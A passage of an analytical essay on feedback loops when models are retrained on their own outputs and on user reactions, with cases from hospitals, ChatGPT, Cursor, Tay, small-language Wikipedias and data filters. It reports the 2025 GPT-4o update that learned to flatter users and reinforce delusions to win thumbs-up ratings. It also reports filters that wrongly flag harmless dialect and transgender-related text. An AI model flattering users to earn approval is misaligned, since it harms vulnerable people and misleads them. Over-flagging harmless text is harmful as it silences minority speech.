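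Hospitals have seen deployed models go wrong as conditions change. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts because the pattern of alerts had shifted, according to ACP Internist. The pandemic caused that shift, not the model's own influence. Vaid and colleagues simulated the whole chain from prediction to treatment to retrained model. To observe that chain in practice, a hospital would need to record which predictions doctors saw and what they did in response, as Vaid and colleagues recommend.

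Those records would also have to identify patient groups, because the losses that Vaid and colleagues report don't show which patients would receive the additional false alarms or whose illness a retrained model would miss.

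## Chatbots retrained on user ratings and conversations

Chatbot companies already log both the model's answers and users' reactions, the kind of records that hospitals would need to start keeping. The companies can therefore retrain on those reactions quickly and cheaply. Outsiders can't see the logs, so much of the public evidence comes from companies' own accounts of updates that went wrong.

### How a rating becomes a reward

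OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it to imitate good answers from people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like the answers. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

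Users rate an answer by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each click applies to one existing answer, but reinforcement learning needs scores for new ones, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate them. The reward model also learns the raters' weaknesses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic in which such models often scored well-written answers that affirmed common misconceptions higher than accurate answers that contradicted the user.

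Developers can also infer ratings from conversations, since a user who replies "that's the wrong year" has in effect rated the answer. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on such replies. About 82% of follow-up messages express no explicit opinion of the previous answer, and the feedback users do give is noisy, especially where safety is involved. For example, a user may complain when a chatbot correctly refuses to give dangerous instructions. The reward models improved when the data came from more users, but an overall improvement doesn't show how well they predict what small groups prefer.

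Models influence all of these data, because users can only react to answers that a model wrote. If a chatbot never answers in a certain dialect, no user can reward it for doing so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to the chatbot's memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

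OpenAI has not published the weights on the reward signals, but an invented example shows how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
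| 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Below a weight of 20%, training favours the candid answer. Above it, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores candour higher.

The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Ratings normalise harm in this way when a user approves of an answer that is bad for them and training treats that answer as preferred.

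OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of the company's two accounts, explains that in this update the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

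### Why the review missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results on the fixed questions generally looked good. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas here the model was harming users who had no bad intent.

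The A/B test results looked good too. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. But the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the test partly rewarded the behaviour it was meant to detect. The bank in the first section made a similar mistake when it graded a new model against the old model's approvals.

A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff who tried it were less happy with it. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway because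 users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, staff had identified the problem before the release, and the company gave more weight to its metrics.

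Even a test with better questions could have missed harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 randomly chosen users would include about 70 of them. If all 70 switched from approving of the model to disapproving, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them might well approve of a model that encouraged their delusions.

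### How much the case proves

OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible because the company had access to the training records and was admitting an embarrassing mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar explanation, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked, but they are reporting what OpenAI's own teams concluded, so their account is not independent confirmation.

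OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either of its accounts and gives no results by user group, although it concedes that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

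The case also concerns only one update, which the company withdrew within days. It covers a single round of collecting ratings of a model's answers and training a new model on them, so we can't tell from it whether flattery would have kept growing with more rounds, as some traits did when Roe and colleagues repeated preference training.

The problem seems to have begun earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company kept GG because it had gains in mathematics, science and coding that an older version lacked. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But a team that compares each release only with the previous one can accept a good deal of drift. It is not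 publicly known whether user ratings also caused the flattery in GG.

Users' reactions can also influence the next model without entering its training data. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder and they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-4o had shaped what these users expected, and their complaints then put pressure on the company to change GPT-5.

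### A habit that outlasted its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest published example of a habit growing over several generations of a commercial chatbot. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4.

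OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as those from all other settings. The reward signal for playful, nerdy answers had favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

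The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. Answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning then became examples for later models to imitate. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

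The reward that started this loop came from the company's own training for a personality, not from user ratings. The case still shows how a rewarded habit can get into the training data and survive after the company withdraws the feature that produced it. A slightly dismissive attitude towards some group of users could get into the data and persist in the same way, but it would be harder to find than mentions of goblins because it has no single word to search for.

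OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. Such a filter can itself erase a small amount of legitimate writing, such as folklore or children's stories. OpenAI checked some of the words and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but it doesn't report how many legitimate uses of the other words it discarded.

### Updates every few hours

Composer, the Cursor coding assistant from the first section, is retrained in a much faster loop, with users' reactions as the reward. In each round, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from conversations with the current model, adjust the model and test it before release. They try to train each version only on reactions to that version, because older reactions make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor says it deploys new versions of its code-completion model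 so quickly because it needs up-to-date reactions. The rewards therefore contain almost no data from outside the loop, and the tests before each release are the main outside check.

In A/B tests, the code that Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, and that a higher-scoring model must be better if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o case shows how important that condition is. Code that a programmer keeps is probably better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, since flattery doesn't make a program run. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so it would miss a security flaw discovered a month later.

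None of these 2026 disclosures gives results by user group. OpenAI compares personalities that users chose, and Cursor reports averages, which can hide a serious loss for a small group. Suppose that all of Cursor's users began with the same rate of dissatisfied messages, and that 5% of them write their instructions in a less common language. If the rate rose by 20% for that 5% and fell by about 4.3% for everyone else, the overall rate would still fall by the reported 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues plan to adapt Composer to particular organisations and types of work. This might help groups with enough data of their own, but Cursor would have to measure them separately.

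### What Tay learned

Companies can also train chatbots on what users write, even when it expresses no opinion of the chatbot. A famous early example is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down after 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. There is little evidence that Tay learned hatred from its users, although people often describe it that way.

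Microsoft encouraged the description by saying that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Ingram, 2016). Before the release, one of its researchers had also said that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. But BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that many of the worst messages came from a "repeat after me" game in which users dictated what Tay would post, so Tay could have produced them without learning anything.

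The game doesn't explain all of Tay's behaviour, because Tay also denied the Holocaust in reply to an ordinary question. Fortune (2016) noted that Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" but did not explain it, so it is unclear whether users' messages changed the model itself or whether Tay stored phrases and reused them. There was at least a feedback loop among the users, because more of them joined in once they saw that Tay would post almost anything. Tay is good evidence that people will deliberately attack a system that learns from them in public, but it provides little evidence about repeated retraining.

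### Whether users' views return as training data

A slower loop may involve users who aren't trying to manipulate the model. A chatbot learns opinions from its users, repeats them authoritatively, and then learns from users it has influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether this loop could leave a whole population stuck on a false belief.

In one mathematical model, a chatbot and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new, imprecise observation. The chatbot then combines all the users' current estimates and tells everyone the result. Users treat the result as independent evidence, but it already includes what they told the chatbot earlier. They therefore count their own opinions twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the chatbot.

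Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that users give to the chatbot's. Because the chatbot adds up the confidence of all N − 1 users, one trip from users to chatbot and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real observations accumulate at a steady rate. Chance errors from the first few rounds soon carry so much weight that later observations can't correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users settle on the truth if and only if the product is 1 or less. In numerical simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs converged on a false value, while runs with a product of 0.9 moved towards the true value.

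With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues consider a relatively weak condition. The condition is weak because the chatbot treats each user's confidence as separate evidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂, so users would have to trust the chatbot more than their own judgement for the product to exceed 1. Qiu and colleagues accept that people give each member of a large group less weight. They also mention factors outside the model that counter false beliefs, such as fact-checking and abilities that chatbots acquire without human data.

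They then simulated the process in text, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The same model also played every part, so its biases may explain some of the agreement.

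### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. Their main diversity measure is high when two randomly chosen concepts share only a very broad theme. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

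If newer models narrow users' ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version replaces an old one. On the main measure, it did at all three switches with enough data. Other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 switch. Over the whole period, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

A stricter test followed individual heavy users and adjusted for language, time and other factors. All six variants of this test showed lower diversity after version switches, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Each variant covered fewer than 300 users. The researchers did not test whether the effect varied by language.

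Comparing the trend before and after a switch is a sensible way to rule out slow changes in who uses chatbots and why. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at programming, for example, people may bring it different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity dropped and call their results early-stage evidence.

A drop in the diversity of concepts also doesn't show that opinions changed, since someone who asks about fewer political topics may hold the same views as before. The study covers only what people wrote to the chatbots. It doesn't trace those messages into a later training set or show that they made the next model narrower, so that effect remains an assumption.

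Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run. Outsiders could test whether a chatbot's answers change people's views by using a browser extension that alters the answers for some volunteers and not for others. To test whether those changed views then affect a retrained model, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with messages from users who saw altered answers and one with messages from the comparison group.

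## Small languages and machine-translated Wikipedia pages

Wikipedia is a good place to watch machine-written text enter the public web because anyone can look up who changed an article and when, whereas outsiders can't read a chatbot company's logs. In languages with few speakers, Wikipedia can be the largest online source of text, and so make up much of the training data for translation systems and chatbots. An MIT Technology Review investigation of September 2025 reported that many pages in such languages are uncorrected machine translations. A poor translation system could fill Wikipedia with errors that later systems then learn as part of the language.

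This could cause both kinds of harm. If a model learns an invented word as correct Greenlandic, the error has become normal. If the translator's stock phrases replace expressions that people still use every day, those expressions may disappear from the data. Sampling can also lose a rare expression by chance, but it doesn't add a stock phrase in its place.

### An edition that its speakers never wrote

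Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers. When Kenneth Wehr, who had studied it, took charge of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he deleted almost all its content. According to MIT Technology Review, people who did not speak the language had written nearly all the articles, a growing number of these writers had pasted in text from machine translators, and one article gave Canada's population as 41.

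On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which manages the policies for new language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental machine translators for Greenlandic, and later tools such as Google Translate, had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language", and the only active administrator had to find and delete it.

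But the committee's first reason was that the edition had never had a viable community. People in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively, and only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, so there were hardly any Greenlandic writers for machine translation to drive away. The case therefore differs from the simulated platforms that lost a group of users by serving them badly. It shows what happens to a small collection of text when almost nobody who can read it maintains it.

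The committee decided that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site where volunteers build trial editions. A project can leave the Incubator again, but this may take years. Wikipedia in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, became a full edition in January 2026 after 16 years there. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), the project had been dormant for many years until a group revived it by mobilising the community and providing technical training. In December 2026, Wikipedia had 348 active editions and 16 closed ones.

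### Inuktitut and four African languages

Inuktitut is related to Greenlandic and spoken in northern Canada. MIT Technology Review audited its Wikipedia edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated parts. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

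The two sets of figures measure different things. An Inuktitut page with one machine-translated paragraph counts as much as a fully machine-translated page, so the share of machine-made text could be well below two-thirds. The African figures cover whole articles, but they are estimates by volunteers who know their editions. Volunteers are also more likely to notice a translation that reads badly than one that reads well.

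The ceiling from *Data Feedback Loops*, δ/(1 − λ), gives a rough idea of how far errors could build up at such shares. Here δ is the most that a translator can add to the error rate of its training text, and λ is the share of new text that it supplies. If δ is 20 percentage points, the ceiling is 33 points above the error rate of human writing when the translator supplies 40% of the new text, and 50 points above it when the translator supplies 60%. In an edition with almost no human writers, like the Greenlandic one, λ is close to 1 and the ceiling is too high to be a useful limit. This calculation treats Wikipedia as the only training text and assumes that people keep writing at the same rate, so it describes a bad case rather than a forecast.

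### From one translator to the next

The start of the loop is well documented. Machine translation systems have little Greenlandic or Inuktitut text to learn from, and the structure of these languages makes the shortage worse. Both build long words from a stem and a string of endings, so one word can express a whole English sentence, and most possible words are rare in any collection of text. The Language Committee's decision and the magazine's audit both show that output from weak translation systems reached Wikipedia.

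There is also good evidence that developers collect such pages in general. The Common Crawl Foundation has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. Visokay and colleagues note that filtered text from this archive goes into the most widely used language models. A page that an editor deletes today remains in the older scans. However, outsiders usually can't find out whether a developer trained on a particular Greenlandic page or filtered it out.

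The effect on the next model is an inference. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ali Mehdi, senior director of Heritage Lab in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec. He says that ChatGPT answers questions in Inuktitut with gibberish, and blames its use of Inuit data without consent or consultation. His company builds Inuktitut tools, and he isn't reporting the results of a test. Even if he describes the output fairly, that doesn't establish the cause. A model trained on very little Inuktitut might produce gibberish even if every sentence in its training data was flawless.

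No published study appears to have measured how much machine-translated Wikipedia pages damage later models trained on them. A developer could measure this by training one translation model on a Wikipedia edition as it stands and another on an equal amount of text from which speakers of the language had removed the faulty pages, then testing both on sentences written by speakers. If the amounts differed, the damage from bad text would be hard to separate from the benefit of having more text.

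Developers already train translators on machine-translated text on purpose. In a common technique called back-translation, they take real Greenlandic sentences, have a machine translate them into rough English, and train the new system to turn that English back into the original Greenlandic. The machine's mistakes are all in the English input, so the system still learns to produce sentences that a person wrote. But on a faulty Wikipedia page the mistakes are in the Greenlandic itself, so a system that learns to write from it learns the mistakes.

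### What generated text does to the wider web

Studies of the web as a whole show how quickly generated text is spreading, but they tell us much less about small languages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took monthly samples of newly published websites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran a commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This is higher than Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% for August 2026, mainly because new websites contain none of the older human writing that still makes up much of the web.

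Dolezal and colleagues then checked whether six properties of the samples rose or fell with the amount of AI text in them:

| Property of the monthly sample | Correlation with AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Share of factual claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Links to other sites | −0.12 | No |
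| Repetitiveness, measured by file compression | −0.02 | No |
| Similarity of writing style | 0.24 | No |

The web therefore seems to be losing variety more clearly in what people write about than in how they write it. But a monthly correlation is weak evidence that AI text is the cause, since anything else that changed steadily after 2022 would also correlate with its spread. A more useful direct comparison found that pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, although both groups were very varied (0.070 against 0.053, on a scale where two identical texts score 1). Some of this difference may arise because people use AI for certain kinds of page, such as marketing.

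The results on style and accuracy offer limited reassurance. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach roughly a third to be statistically significant, so a moderate loss of stylistic variety could have gone undetected. The style measure also compares only which three-character sequences appear near the start of each text. In a survey that accompanied the study, 83% of US adults leaned towards agreeing that distinct writing styles are disappearing, which the study's data neither confirm nor rule out.

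Dolezal and colleagues kept only English text. Visokay and colleagues included other languages and estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The gap is widening, as the share has risen since January 2025 by 10.8 percentage points a year on English-only pages and by 4.8 on pages without English.

The 17.0% figure pools every language except English, so German and Japanese count for far more than Greenlandic. We therefore can't conclude from it that small languages are safer. If a language supplied one in a thousand of these pages and the share of AI text in its pages went from 17% to 100%, the pooled figure would rise by less than a tenth of a point, well within the estimate's uncertainty of about 1.5 points either way.

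AI text is also harder to detect outside English. One of Visokay and colleagues' two detectors caught only about 15% of the AI text in a test covering nine languages, so they relied on the other for non-English pages. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which would exclude many of the short articles that the Language Committee described.

A developer who judges pages by their site's reputation could also be misled. Visokay and colleagues ranked whole domains by centrality and found the least AI text in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia. All language editions of Wikipedia share one domain, so a nonsensical page in a tiny edition gets the same rank as a carefully edited page in English.

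### Who can correct the pages

One reply to these worries is that Wikipedia's editors can delete faulty pages, as Wehr did. That depends on having enough editors who know the language. The number of articles per active user in December 2026 gives a rough idea of the workload:

| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | 29 |
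| Zulu | 13,118 | 43 | 305 |
| Māori | 8,069 | 17 | 475 |
| Swahili | 140,354 | 220 | 638 |
| Welsh | 284,942 | 178 | 1,601 |
| Tatar | 710,331 | 106 | 6,701 |

A high ratio doesn't mean the articles are bad, and active users don't necessarily speak the language. But if someone pasted in 1,000 poor translations, each active user of the Māori edition would have about 59 to check, while the English edition has more than 250 active users for each such page. Adding a machine-translated page takes minutes, but repairing it requires someone who can read both the original and the translation. Developers could filter out the bad pages instead, but a filter that can't distinguish good Greenlandic from bad may also remove the little real writing there is.

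Models can also help small communities write. Dolezal and colleagues say they can help people who write in a second language or have limited literacy, and can translate knowledge into languages that have little of it online. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit who is building a translation and learning tool called Eskimo AI, told Baker that AI has enormous potential to help people learn Inuktitut. People need this help with or without a retraining loop, because younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017, according to Canadian survey data.

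Whether such a tool improves later models depends on how thoroughly people correct its drafts before publishing them. Suppose the tool gets 30 of 100 sentences wrong. If a user publishes them unread, the next model learns from text with a 30% error rate. If a speaker first corrects 25 of the wrong sentences, the rate falls to 5%. Heritage Lab developed its Inuktitut translator with community members to make it accurate, and the developers Baker interviewed want communities to keep ownership of such tools.

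Correction has a limit, because a speaker who checks a draft will fix a wrong word but may leave a correct, ordinary phrase where they would themselves have written a local one. The text can then be free of errors and still contain fewer of the expressions that only a small group uses.

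## Which patterns a retrained model ought to keep

Developers who retrain a model have to decide which patterns are worth keeping across whole datasets. They need to compare the new data with a baseline to say that retraining has amplified one pattern or erased another, and they can't determine by measurement which baseline is right.

### Four possible baselines

Imagine a dialect that made up 2% of a model's original training text, although 10% of the people the model serves speak it. After several generations it makes up 4%. Whether that is too much or too little depends on the baseline:

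| Baseline | Dialect's proper share | Verdict on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2% | Twice its due |
| Present population | 10% | Less than half its due |
| Equal shares for five varieties of the language | 20% | A fifth of its due |
| A share agreed with speakers to make up for past neglect | 30% | Less than a seventh of its due |

The original data are the obvious baseline for measuring what the retraining loop has changed, but they may represent a group badly from the start. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of African American English read samples from C4, an open collection of English web text for training language models. They thought 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-made, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model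 that kept this distribution perfectly would preserve a distorted version of the dialect.

Matching the present population corrects for differences in who publishes on the web. But a developer still has to choose between the country's population and the service's users, who will include few members of any group the service has driven away. The population also carries the effects of past decisions. Wyllie and colleagues give the example of American housing maps from the 1930s, which probably steered loans away from Black and Jewish neighbourhoods and so limited Black home ownership for generations. A lending model that mirrors today's homeowners treats that result as normal, and Hardt's stable signal would include it too.

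Equal shares give small groups more examples, but the outcome depends on who defines the groups. If linguists split the dialect in the table into northern and southern varieties, there are six varieties instead of five, and the dialect's combined share rises from 20% to 33%. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas in their resampling method, STAR, but conceded that no distribution can neutrally determine the best mixture of groups.

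The patterns a group wants a model to understand may also differ from those it wants the model to write. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. For those users, a model should recognise African American English much more often than it writes it, so recognition and writing need separate target shares.

### The case for redress

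The fourth baseline comes from algorithmic reparation, the ethical position that inspired STAR. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) present it in *Algorithmic Reparation* as an alternative to the usual methods for making models fair. They argue that those methods assume a society that rewards merit, in which unfairness comes only from human prejudice and faulty statistics. If society is itself unequal, a model that treats everyone alike will reproduce the inequality. They therefore want models to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived of them.

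Davis and colleagues' main example is a recruitment tool Amazon developed in 2014. The tool did not use applicants' gender, but it was trained on ten years of the company's employment data, which came mostly from men. It marked down applicants who had attended women's colleges or belonged to women's organisations. When Amazon tried to fix this, the tool kept picking up new proxies for gender, and Amazon eventually retired it. Davis and colleagues would have given the model each applicant's gender and raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. If that failed, they would not have used machine learning for hiring at all.

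The argument depends on the premise that no option is neutral. Any way of distributing jobs or loans reduces, reinforces or worsens existing inequalities, and automation tends to entrench the result because its decisions look objective and are hard to inspect or undo. Retraining makes this premise more convincing because a lender's past refusals also shape the records its next model learns from.

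This is a good reason to think the original distribution needs a defence, but it doesn't establish how large a correction should be. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the case at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

### Who sets the target, and who checks it

Even people who sympathise with redress disagree about what it requires. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, finds the approach compelling but notes that philosophers dispute the definition of reparations. Davis and colleagues answer that affected communities and developers should build the systems together, and that professional archivists should help choose the data. They point to Data for Black Lives, an organisation reportedly training former prisoners in data science to take part in criminal justice reform. This leaves open what to do when the participants disagree.

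Another objection is that redress can make a model look worse. Suppose earlier raters marked 40 of 100 dialect messages as offensive, and speakers of the dialect would mark only 20 of those 40. A model that agrees perfectly with the speakers makes 20 mistakes by the old labels, all on that group's messages. Its measured accuracy falls, and the gap between groups may grow, as it did when Wyllie and colleagues applied STAR to handwritten digits. But a model that had deteriorated could show the same fall, so anyone who defends the lower score needs separate evidence that the old labels were wrong.

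Such evidence is easier to find for opinions than for outcomes. A borrower's default is real even if past injustice contributed to it, and it can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. Davis and colleagues would still adjust for the causes of a group's higher recorded risk. In criminal justice, for instance, they suggest requiring a higher risk score before a court treats a Black defendant as likely to reoffend, because police have arrested Black people disproportionately. This policy is coherent, but it depends on a judgement about who should bear the consequences of past injustice, and records of arrests or defaults can't provide that judgement.

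*Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) explains that European law bans both direct and indirect discrimination. The ban on direct discrimination rests on treating like cases alike. The ban on indirect discrimination covers neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group, and it reflects the idea that correcting existing inequalities may require treating groups differently. Davis and colleagues accept that legal limits on using race or gender in hiring and lending could block their proposal.

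### Why removing harm can remove a dialect

Whatever baseline they choose, developers face a conflict, because preventing one harm of retraining can worsen the other. They delete harmful text before training to stop harmful output from becoming normal, but minority speech can share words with abuse, and a filter that looks for those words deletes both. To prevent erasure, they protect rare text, but a rule that protects everything unusual can also protect abuse, as with Hashimoto and colleagues' training method.

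The creators of C4, a collection of web text, deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally written to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with and without this step. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents that a classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it assigned to White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual topics. Others concerned medicine, law or politics.

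The 42% is less exact than it looks, because the classifier had learned dialects from tweets. When native speakers checked a sample of its choices for Deas and colleagues, they found features of African American English in fewer than half. Some of the pages were just lists of search terms and rappers' names. Still, Deas and colleagues found that the same classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American English before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%, while C4 as a whole shrank by about 8%. The blocklist partly worked as intended, since the remaining dialect texts were less often inappropriate or stereotyping than the full set, but the native speakers still judged 29% of them inappropriate for a model to generate.

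A classifier that processes whole sentences can make the same mistake if its labels contain it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained one on about 25,000 tweets rated by crowdworkers. It flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English.

### Current filters

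Newer filters still have this problem, though the group most affected varies by filter. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on sentences that named people. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but the two filters that scored quality by similarity to Wikipedia or other approved text removed sentences naming men more often, and removed far more text overall.

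Some filters, called guardrails, are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails on sentences from the web that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. Two linguistics students would have kept about 90% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500. This is not a general error rate, because the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with cases on which the systems disagreed.

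In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using the same requests in standard English and in five dialects. A language model wrote the dialect versions, so they may not match how speakers write. An open-source filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English and 32.4% in African American English. It flagged fewer in Jamaican dialect than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation system missed more harmful requests in both dialects than in standard English. Random typing errors that altered the text by a similar amount didn't produce the same effect, so the filters were apparently reacting to the dialects themselves.

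Both kinds of error may have the same cause. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that filters judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is harmless from an older sister planning a surprise present but alarming from an adult stranger. If a filter can't tell these cases apart, making it less sensitive leaves a group less protected, while making it more sensitive silences more of the group's ordinary speech. Two of the three authors work for an online safety company, which might profit from this diagnosis. Their tests do support the claim about existing systems. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and 51 of the 55 combinations were worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording.

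None of these audits trained a language model on the filtered text, so they show what disappears from the data but not how much worse the next model becomes.

### The trade-off in numbers

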